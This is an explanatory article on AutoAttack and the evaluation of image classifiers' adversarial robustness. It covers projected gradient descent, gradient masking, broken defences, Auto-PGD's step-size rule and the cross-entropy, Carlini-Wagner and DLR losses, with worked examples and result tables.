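# AutoAttack and the Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness, Including Models with Random Outputs

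## Measuring robustness, and why early figures were too high

AutoAttack tests how well an image classifier withstands inputs altered to fool it. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* as the minimum test for any new defence, meaning any change to a model or its training that should make the model harder to fool. The software runs four attacks with fixed settings against a trained model and reports the share of test images on which none of them succeeds. Croce and Hein built it because published robustness figures kept turning out too high. A defence credited with 50% accuracy under attack could have 0% once other researchers attacked it more carefully.

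### Adversarial examples and threat models

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class. CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset of small colour photographs, has ten classes, so a classifier for it computes ten logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within a stated limit, so that the prediction is wrong. Without the limit, the task would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog.

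The threat model sets the limit. For an original image x whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, it is usually the set of images z with

$$\|z - x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d,$$

where d is the number of pixel values and ε the radius. Under the l-infinity norm the attacker may change every pixel value, but none of them by more than ε. Under the l2 norm the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can spend it on a few pixels or spread it thinly. The usual l-infinity radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255: image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and each value may move up or down by eight. A common l2 radius on the same dataset is 0.5.

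An l-infinity radius of 0.5 or more is too large to be meaningful, because an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that Uri Shaham, Yutaro Yamada and Sahand Negahban had reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7. The attack behind that figure must have missed adversarial examples.

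A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's gradients, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, following the cryptographic principle that security should not depend on a secret method. They concede that small l-infinity and l2 changes are a poor match for what real attackers do, but consider them worth studying because a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. A model that withstands them may still fail under those conditions.

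### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Robust accuracy is the share of test points that the model still classifies correctly after attack. The quantity people want is stricter: the share for which the model is right on every image in the threat model,

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|z-x_i\|_p\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the model assigns } z \text{ to class } y_i\big],$$

with $y_i$ the correct class of image $x_i$. Nobody can compute that minimum by trying everything. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and at radius 8/255 each can take up to 17 whole-number levels, which gives about 17 to the power 3,072 candidates.

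Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack is a directed search for such failures. If it finds an adversarial example for an image, the model is not robust on that image, but a failed search does not show whether no adversarial example exists or the attack missed it. Because images with missed adversarial examples are counted as robust, the measured robust accuracy of a deterministic model, one that always gives the same output for the same input, is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

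Most models have only an upper bound on their robust accuracy, but a few also have a proven lower bound. One network in Croce and Hein's evaluation, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, came with a mathematical proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points. The network's developers had reported 96.38%.

The bound also holds only if the attack stayed within the threat model, because larger changes make a model look weaker than it is. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) had to correct an earlier version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* because a bug had produced changes ten times larger than the defence allowed.

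### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks turn the search into hill climbing. The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and uses the gradient to find out which way to push each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of length ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and corrects each one:

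$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(x^{(k)}, y\big)\Big).$$

Here L is the loss, y the correct class, η the step size and Π the projection, which moves a point outside the threat model to the nearest point inside it. For l-infinity, the projection clips each pixel to its allowed range. If a pixel started at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and the radius is 8, it may range from 92 to 108, so a step that takes it from 107 to 109 is clipped to 108. For l2, the update uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection scales any change longer than ε down to length ε. In both cases, the result must also be a valid image.

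The user of the formula chooses the step size, the number of iterations, the number of restarts and the loss. If the step size is too small, the search moves slowly, and if it is too large, the search overshoots. Restarts repeat the search from different random points in the threat model, in case one run ends at a poor local maximum. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, and its gradient can vanish when a model is very confident.

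These choices change the reported accuracy considerably. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and attacked it at a radius of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, and PGD with step size 2 reduced it to 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. An author who tested the same network only with FGSM could have reported accuracy about ten points higher than under twenty-step PGD. Restarts also mattered. On their MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps from one starting point, 90.4% after 40 steps with 20 restarts, and 89.3% after 100 steps with 20 restarts.

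Mądry and colleagues nonetheless conjectured that networks robust to PGD would also be robust to other attacks that rely on gradients. They had started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence for the networks they examined, which they had trained either normally or on adversarial examples. But it is weak evidence for models whose gradients don't help an attack find adversarial examples, and many later defences produced such models.

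### Gradient masking

In an undefended model, the gradient of the loss at the original image points towards adversarial examples within the permitted radius, and PGD follows it to reach them. If the loss is made flat immediately around the image but left unchanged at the adversarial examples, the gradient at the starting point is zero, so PGD does not move, however many iterations it runs. The model then looks robust even though all the adversarial examples remain.

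This is gradient masking, in which a property of the model makes its gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) contains almost exactly this picture and a way around it. The attacker uses the gradients of a substitute, a second model trained to imitate the first. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so an image that fools the substitute frequently fools the defended model too.

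*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports an experiment on defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the class probabilities produced by another network. FGSM did badly when applied directly to the distilled MNIST model, but adversarial examples made by applying FGSM to an undistilled substitute succeeded against the distilled model at every defence setting tested.

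A loss surface can also mislead an attack by being too rough. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied large image networks trained on adversarial examples from single-step attacks. Such a network can lower its training loss without becoming robust, by curving the surface close to each image so that a single step goes in the wrong direction. In the network they examined most closely, the gradients were on average larger than in an ordinary one (0.17 against 0.10), so flatness did not explain why single-step attacks failed. But single-step and multi-step attacks pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.02, compared with 0.13 in the ordinary network (identical directions would give 1). *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) plots the loss along the gradient's direction. In an undefended network, the loss rises quickly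 and stays high. With masked gradients, it jumps near the image and drops straight back, so a full-length step can end where the loss is low again. Tramèr and colleagues overcame the problem by taking a small random step before computing the gradient.

### Defences published, then broken

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. They recommended testing defences against strong iterative attacks and against an attacker who knows about the defence, and noted that most of the papers they had examined followed none of their recommendations.

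*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built. It identified three mechanisms. Some defences contain an operation with no usable derivative. Some draw random numbers at test time, so a single gradient is only a noisy sample, which can be remedied by averaging over many draws. Others run such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the threat model that each defence's own paper had chosen.

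The defence called thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of digits, one per threshold, each of which is 1 if the value exceeds that threshold and 0 otherwise. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually flips no digit, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when computing the model's output, but replaced its steps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. This approximate gradient was accurate enough to break the defence.

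| Defence (l-infinity, ε = 0.031) | Dataset | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the attack by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding of the image | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

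Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for adversarial training, in which the network trains on PGD examples generated afresh as it learns. They measured 47% accuracy for the version by Mądry and colleagues at the same radius. The model in the second row of the table, which adds thermometer encoding to adversarial training, is therefore weaker than one using adversarial training alone. The thermometer paper's own results included a warning sign, since adversarial examples transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%. A black-box attacker has less information, so when a black-box attack does better, the white-box attack is probably failing for some reason other than the model's robustness.

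Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into guidelines in 2019. Several are checks that the attack is working properly. Doubling the iterations should not make it more successful, an attack that may change the image without limit should succeed on every image, and gradient-free attacks should do worse than gradient-based ones. Above all, they asked evaluators to use an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. They considered state-of-the-art attacks at their default settings insufficient, because those settings were tuned against older defences. They also warned readers not to follow the checklist mechanically, since a worthless defence could satisfy every item on it.

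*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents attacks on thirteen more published defences. Most of these attacks were developed by finding a loss on which gradient descent could make progress, choosing a method to optimise it, and repeating the process using lessons from the previous attempt.

### What "parameter-free" means

Croce and Hein called the guidelines seminal but observed that even authors who tried to follow them could produce a poor evaluation. They attributed this to the lack of a protocol that worked reliably without someone tuning its parameters for every new defence. The person tuning the attack often hopes it will fail, and a badly chosen step size can make it fail just as a good defence would. Their evidence for this explanation is indirect. Without any tuning, AutoAttack gave a lower robustness figure than the original papers for 48 of 49 deterministic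 models, which shows that the earlier attacks were too weak but doesn't establish the reason in each case.

"Parameter-free" means that the user does not have to tune the attacks' many settings, and supplies only the model, the test images, the norm and the radius. Croce and Hein fixed values such as 100 iterations for each run of a gradient-based attack and 5,000 queries for the black-box attack in advance, and used them for every deterministic model, dataset and norm. The step size, the most troublesome choice in PGD, follows a rule that responds to the progress of the search.

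Fixed settings make results comparable and prevent researchers from tuning an attack badly, but they also prevent the careful tuning that Carlini and colleagues had asked for. AutoAttack can therefore still overestimate the robustness of a defence unlike the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues, including Croce and Hein, found this with a defence that combines predictions from noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack but about 11% under their adaptive attack.

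## Auto-PGD, a gradient attack that sets its own step size

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its step size based on the search's progress. Croce and Hein designed it to correct three faults in how researchers usually ran PGD.

The first fault is the fixed step size, which does not guarantee convergence even on a convex problem, where there are no poor local optima.

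PGD's steps also do not depend on its iteration budget. From the same starting point, the first 100 steps of a 1,000-iteration run are the same as those of a 100-iteration run. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the step size was extremely small, and extremely small steps did not give better final results. PGD with 1,000 iterations may therefore be hardly stronger than PGD with 50.

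The third fault is that PGD uses the same step size whether the loss has risen at every iteration or has oscillated for the last thirty.

Some earlier attacks changed the step size on a fixed schedule. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) suggested starting at 0.1 and dividing the step size by ten halfway through the run and again at three quarters, though only as a starting point for tuning. This schedule takes the number of iterations into account, but it shortens the step even when the longer one is still working. APGD checks the step size at scheduled points in the run, and whether it changes depends on the loss.

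### One iteration

Each APGD iteration starts with an ordinary PGD step to a provisional point z, and then mixes in part of the previous move:

$$z^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)}\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(x^{(k)},y\big)\Big),$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\big(z^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\big(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)}\big)\Big).$$

Π is the projection, as before. Under the l2 norm, the gradient scaled to length 1 replaces the sign of the gradient. The constant α is 0.75, so each move adds three quarters of the current gradient step to a quarter of the previous move. Croce and Hein added the second part, called momentum, because the early steps are very long and they wanted the previous direction to keep some influence.

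Suppose again that a pixel may range from 92 to 108, with a radius of 8. It was at 96 one iteration ago and is now at 104, the gradient points down, and the step size is 16. The step would take the pixel to 88, which the projection clips to 92. Plain PGD would use 92 as the next value. APGD instead starts from 104 and adds three quarters of the move to 92 (−9) and a quarter of the previous move from 96 to 104 (+2), which gives 97.

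The step of 16 in this example is APGD's starting value, 2ε. Under the l-infinity norm, each pixel's allowed range is 2ε wide, so the provisional step puts every pixel with a nonzero gradient at one end of its range. At this stage APGD searches the whole threat model in large jumps. As the step shrinks, the search concentrates on a smaller region. Croce and Hein call these two stages exploration and exploitation.

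APGD keeps track of the point with the highest loss so far. The code in *apgd eval*, a copy of AutoAttack's APGD file hosted on Hugging Face, separately stores any point that the model misclassifies, so an adversarial example found at iteration 30 still counts even if the search later moves away from it.

### When the step shrinks

APGD reviews the step size only at certain iterations, called checkpoints. They divide the run into periods. If $t_j$ is the share of the budget that the j-th period takes up, Croce and Hein's rule amounts to

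$$t_1 = 0.22, \qquad t_{j+1} = \max\{t_j - 0.03,\ 0.06\}.$$

With a budget of N iterations, the j-th checkpoint falls at iteration $\lceil (t_1 + \dots + t_j)\,N\rceil$.

The first period takes up 22% of the iterations, and each later period is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints are at 0, 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first period leaves time for exploration. Later checkpoints are closer together because small steps tend to raise the loss often but only slightly.

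At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds.

1. Fewer than a fraction ρ of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, with ρ = 0.75.
2. APGD did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

The second condition catches a case that the first one misses. Suppose the loss rises in four small steps, drops back in one large step and then repeats the cycle. Four steps in five raise the loss, so the first condition does not hold, but the second does because the best loss has stopped improving. The second condition cannot apply straight after a halving, so a new step size gets at least one full period before a lack of improvement alone can trigger another halving.

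When APGD halves its step size, it restarts from the best point found so far. Smaller steps make the search more local, so it makes sense to search around that point.

| Checkpoint (100 iterations) | 22 | 41 | 57 | 70 | 80 | 87 | 93 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps since the last checkpoint | 22 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Rises in loss needed to avoid condition 1 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
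| Smallest possible step afterwards, if ε = 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

The code halves the step size when the share of rises is exactly 75%, while the paper's formula keeps it unchanged. With 100 iterations, this matters only at checkpoint 57, where the share can be exactly 75% (12 rises out of 16).

None of this adds much computation. Like PGD, APGD needs one forward and one backward pass per iteration, and the checks use loss values from those passes. The code also keeps a separate step size for each image, so an image on which the search has stalled can have a step size of 2 while another image in the same batch still has a step size of 16.

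### A run through two checkpoints

Suppose APGD attacks one CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and a budget of 100 iterations. It starts with a step size of 16 at a random point in the threat model, where the loss is 0.4.

In the first 22 iterations, the loss rises 18 times and falls 4 times, and its highest value is 0.9. Condition 1 does not hold because it requires fewer than 16.5 rises. In the code, condition 2 cannot apply at the first checkpoint because there is no earlier checkpoint to compare with. APGD therefore keeps the step size at 16 and continues from its current point.

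Over the next 19 iterations, the loss reaches 1.1 at iteration 33, then goes up and down, and is 0.95 at iteration 41. It has risen in 11 of the 19 iterations, which is below the threshold of 14.25, so condition 1 now holds, even though the best loss has improved from 0.9 to 1.1. APGD halves the step to 8, returns to the point from iteration 33 and searches around it for 16 iterations, until the checkpoint at iteration 57.

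PGD with a fixed step of 16 would have continued from the point with loss 0.95 and probably kept bouncing. With a fixed step of 2, it would have bounced less, but it might have used all its iterations on a hill close to the starting point.

### How much the constants matter

The user of APGD sets only the number of iterations, but its designers still had to choose several constants: 0.75 (used twice), 2ε, 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06. If the results were very sensitive to these constants, APGD would only have moved the tuning problem from the user to its designers.

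Some evidence suggests that the exact checkpoint constants matter little. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) introduced an attack that chooses its directions differently from APGD but uses the same step-size rule. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) used an automated search to replace that attack's checkpoint constants of 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 with 0.43, 0.24 and 0.08. With 100 iterations, this moves the first check from iteration 22 to iteration 43. On five robust models and two losses, robust accuracy changed by at most 0.21 points. Another setting from the search delayed the first check until iteration 69 and changed robust accuracy by at most 0.26 points. The experiment used a different attack and only five models, so it doesn't show whether the constants matter for APGD on unusual defences.

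An APGD result is hard to interpret without the number of iterations. Torchattacks, a library of ready-made attacks, includes a version of APGD with the same constants but a default of 10 iterations instead of 100. With only 10, rounding puts the first check after two iterations and further checks after every iteration, so a single fall in the loss is enough to halve the step size, and the exploration stage almost disappears.

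Researchers still use the scheme largely as Croce and Hein designed it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a new defence, describes the scheme as part of its evaluation. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) changes the losses and the initialisation but keeps the step-size rule.

### APGD against PGD

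Croce and Hein first compared the two attacks on four robust networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, and APGD with budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations. APGD reached a higher cross-entropy loss at every budget, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. It adapted to larger budgets by extending its exploration stage, so its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher. PGD levelled off below APGD's final loss at every step size.

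The larger comparison covered 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. It included six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. Croce and Hein ran the comparison with each of three losses: cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner loss (the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one) and DLR, which rescales that gap.

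| Loss | Models on which APGD did at least as well as the best of six PGD versions | Average robust accuracy: APGD | PGD with momentum, ε/4 | PGD with momentum, 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% | 54.70% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% | 50.25% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% | 49.47% |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The counts include two ties with cross-entropy and one with each of the other losses. Croce and Hein compared APGD's averages with those of momentum PGD at ε/4, because that version gave the lowest accuracy of the six on the most models. Averaged over the models, however, their results show slightly lower accuracy for momentum PGD at 2ε with all three losses. Against that version, APGD's lead with DLR is 0.94 points instead of 1.94.

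APGD's lead of about one point is modest, and it is even smaller on an ordinary adversarially trained network. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 44.81% under the best PGD version with cross-entropy and 44.56% under APGD. However, an evaluator has to run all six PGD versions to know which is best. The more relevant risk is that an evaluator picks a single step size and chooses badly. On one CIFAR-10 network, for which the defence's own paper had reported 58.6%, plain PGD with the DLR loss gave 61.40% at a step size of ε/10, 53.79% at ε/4 and 38.23% at 2ε. APGD gave 40.69% without anyone choosing a step size. That is 2.5 points above the best PGD result, compared with 23 points for the worst step size.

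The choice of loss mattered far less on the six models trained for l2 robustness. On each model, all seven attacks were within 0.4 points of one another.

### Where a very large fixed step does better

Some version of PGD beat APGD in 25 cases across the three losses, and in 21 of them the winning version used the extreme step size of 2ε. Many of the margins were tiny (five of the eleven with cross-entropy were less than a tenth of a point), but on five CIFAR-10 networks, plain PGD at 2ε was the best attack under all three losses. These networks come from four papers on modified forms of adversarial training. The table gives their robust accuracy under cross-entropy attacks, with the network of Mądry and colleagues for comparison.

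| Network | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | PGD with momentum, 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.99% | 44.56% |
| Feature scattering | 66.79% | 57.31% | 61.15% | 62.03% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.42% | 62.52% | 68.88% | 69.36% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 58.24% | 51.29% | 54.17% | 54.80% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, first network | 60.61% | 54.96% | 56.89% | 57.19% |
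| Bilateral adversarial training, second network | 69.10% | 61.03% | 67.71% | 67.77% |

On the network of Mądry and colleagues, a step of 2ε is the worst choice, but on the other five it beats ε/4 by 5 to 10 points. Croce and Hein think these defences probably cause gradient masking, meaning that they distort the loss surface so that following the gradient no longer works well. With a step of 2ε, plain PGD moves every pixel to one end of its range, computes the gradient there and moves the pixels again, so a run of 100 iterations tries up to 100 widely separated corners of the threat model. They describe this as an "informed random search". If the gradient near the starting image is misleading, a search with short steps stays in the misleading region, while one with large steps may still find an adversarial example.

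The table suggests that momentum, more than the halving rule, explains why APGD did worse than plain PGD on these five networks when both began with a step of 2ε. Adding momentum to PGD at 2ε made it between 1.9 and 6.7 points worse, while APGD, which uses momentum and also halves its step, was less than a point behind PGD with momentum. Momentum pulls pixels back from the ends of their ranges, as in the earlier example where a pixel stopped at 97 instead of 92, so the search visits less extreme points. This explanation is an inference, because Croce and Hein did not run APGD without momentum.

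A better step size would not have been enough for these networks. On the adversarial interpolation network, with the cross-entropy loss, switching from APGD to the best PGD version lowers robust accuracy by about 7 points, from 69.36% to 62.52%. Keeping APGD but replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowers it by about 20 points, to 49.43%.

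## The two loss functions

AutoAttack runs APGD with two losses, cross-entropy and a targeted form of DLR. Attacks maximize a loss because the prediction itself is either right or wrong, which gives them no gradient to follow. The gradients of different losses point in different directions, and on some networks an attack finds adversarial examples with one loss but not with another.

The table shows five CIFAR-10 networks from Croce and Hein's comparison of APGD with six versions of PGD. For each loss, it gives the lowest robust accuracy that any of the seven attacks reached at a radius of about 8/255.

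| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87% | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81% | 79% | 40% | 44% |
| Pang and colleagues, without adversarial training | 94% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90% | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second network | 93% | 61% | 57% | 35% |

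Someone who tested the third network with cross-entropy alone would have reported 86% robust accuracy for a model that has almost none.

### Cross-entropy and its vanishing gradient

Write $z_i$ for the logit of class i and $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ for its probability. The cross-entropy loss for an image of class y is

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the last term is the average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the probabilities. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the whole gradient with respect to the image is

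$$\nabla \mathrm{CE} = -\nabla z_y + \sum_i p_i \nabla z_i = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,(\nabla z_i - \nabla z_y).$$

Each term pushes one wrong logit up relative to the correct one, weighted by that wrong class's probability. If the model assigns the correct class a probability very close to one, the wrong classes' probabilities are all close to zero, and so is the gradient.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size, so a tiny gradient is a problem only if the computer rounds it to exactly zero. The sign is then zero too, and the pixel does not move.

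Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, worked out that this depends on the gap between the largest and second-largest logits. In single precision, the 32-bit number format that most networks use, the gradient becomes exactly zero once the gap reaches about 103. The threshold is about 17 in half precision and 744 in double precision.

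A network can exceed these thresholds without being any more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 1,000 makes the gaps between them 1,000 times larger but doesn't change any prediction, so the network has the same adversarial examples as before.

Croce and Hein ran this experiment in reverse on the network of Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and attacked each version with 100 iterations of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, using 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling the logits alone made the same attack work, giving a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

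The logit gaps that Yu and Xu later measured on this network are in the thousands. If an image has a gap of 10,000, dividing by 10 leaves 1,000, which is still too large for single precision, while dividing by 1,000 leaves 10, which is small enough. The zero gradients also explain why all seven cross-entropy attacks in the comparison of step sizes gave exactly 78.94% on this network, since the step size makes no difference when the gradient is zero.

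### The Carlini-Wagner loss

Carlini and Wagner avoided the exponentials by using the logits directly:

$$\mathrm{CW} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

This loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong, and it cannot underflow as cross-entropy does. It still grows with the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle cause gradient masking here too. Ordinarily, however, multiplying the logits by a constant does not change the gradient's sign or direction. Carlini-Wagner was the strongest of the three losses on the network of Atzmon and colleagues, which has very large logits.

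### DLR and its targeted form

The difference of logits ratio divides the Carlini-Wagner loss by another difference of logits. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3} \ge \dots$, Croce and Hein define it as

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change either difference. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant scales both differences by the same factor, so the factor cancels. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the input correctly and positive when it doesn't.

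DLR needs at least three classes. With two, the obvious substitute for the denominator is the gap between the two logits, but the loss would then equal −1 on every correctly classified image, so its gradient would be zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) ran into this problem when attacking classifiers that decide whether a ballot is marked. It kept only the numerator, which is the Carlini-Wagner loss.

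The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. For a correctly classified image, let r be the gap between the correct logit and the runner-up, divided by the gap between the correct logit and the third-largest. Differentiating DLR gives

$$\nabla\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{1}{z_y - z_{\pi_3}}\Big[\nabla z_{\pi_2} - (1-r)\,\nabla z_y - r\,\nabla z_{\pi_3}\Big].$$

The Carlini-Wagner loss pushes the runner-up logit up and the correct logit down with equal weight. The DLR loss pushes the runner-up logit up just as hard, but splits the downward push between the correct logit and the third-largest. It therefore favours images on which the runner-up logit is close to the correct logit and well above the third-largest. Croce and Hein describe this as a bias towards changing the decision.

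The targeted version aims at one chosen wrong class t:

$$\text{Targeted-DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}.$$

The targeted DLR loss has a different denominator because the target class may have the third-largest logit. With the original denominator, the loss would then stay at −1 while the model classified the input correctly. Averaging the third- and fourth-largest logits avoids this, but raises the minimum number of classes from three to four.

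### An example with four classes

Suppose a model gives an image the logits (6, 4, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. After subtracting the largest logit from each, the exponentials are 1, 0.135, 0.007 and 0.002, which add up to 1.145. The probability of the correct class is therefore 1/1.145, or about 0.87. DLR is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4, and targeted DLR towards the second class is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 0.5), or about −0.36.

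Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes the largest exponential for a wrong class to e^−200, or about 10^−87, which rounds to zero in single precision.

| | Logits (6, 4, 1, 0) | Logits (600, 400, 100, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.87 | 1 |
| Weight of each logit in the cross-entropy gradient | −0.126, 0.118, 0.006, 0.002 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | −2 | −200 |
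| DLR | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Targeted DLR, second class | −0.36 | −0.36 |

Both models make the same decision on every image, but a cross-entropy attack on the second cannot leave its starting point here.

### No loss wins everywhere

In APGD, DLR beat Carlini-Wagner by only about a point on average. Croce and Hein chose DLR mainly because it failed less badly. Comparing the best attack for each loss, Carlini-Wagner was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network, and never more than 5 points better. The widest gap was on the second bilateral network (56.71% for Carlini-Wagner against 35.15% for DLR). DLR was about 4 points worse on the network of Atzmon and colleagues.

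Cross-entropy was the strongest of the three losses against the network of Mądry and colleagues, giving a robust accuracy more than a percentage point lower than either of the others. It also keeps reducing the model's confidence in the correct class, which helps against models with random outputs, where one wrong answer may not be enough. AutoAttack therefore uses both cross-entropy and DLR.

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) combines losses within a single run. For example, PGD might maximize the cross-entropy loss for the first half of its iterations, then continue from the same point with the Carlini-Wagner loss.

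### Imbalanced gradients

Some attacks fail for reasons unrelated to the size of the logits. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) separately examines the two parts of the Carlini-Wagner loss, one that raises the highest wrong logit and one that lowers the correct logit. Their gradients can push a pixel in opposite directions, and the attack then follows the larger gradient even if it doesn't lead to an adversarial example.

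Their toy example has one input, which starts at 0 and can move anywhere between −2 and 2. Lowering the correct logit requires moving right, while raising the wrong one requires moving left. The first gradient is larger, so the attack ends at 2, where the model still classifies the input correctly, and misses the adversarial example at −2.

PGD also succeeded more often on four real networks when it only raised the highest wrong logit than when it used the full loss. These networks were trained with sensible adversarial learning, feature scattering, bilateral adversarial training and adversarial interpolation. On an ordinary adversarially trained network, ignoring half the loss weakened the attack, as expected.

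Ma and colleagues suspected that label smoothing, which trains a network to give some probability to the wrong classes, only appeared to improve robustness. Their tests showed that the apparent improvement came from the weakness of PGD. A network without adversarial training had 0% robust accuracy under PGD. Label smoothing raised this to 10.86%, but their own attack reduced it to 0%. With adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, while accuracy under their attack barely changed, from 44.70% to 44.54%.

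Their attack, Margin Decomposition, uses only one part of the loss for the first 20 of its 100 steps, then the full loss for the rest. The part it starts with alternates from one restart to the next. The table compares the attack with DLR on three of the affected networks.

| Attack | Sensible adversarial learning | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted DLR | 50.54% | 51.82% | 52.87% |
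| Margin Decomposition | 39.91% | 42.16% | 45.07% |
| Targeted DLR | 35.94% | 37.29% | 37.53% |
| Targeted Margin Decomposition | 34.87% | 36.72% | 37.54% |
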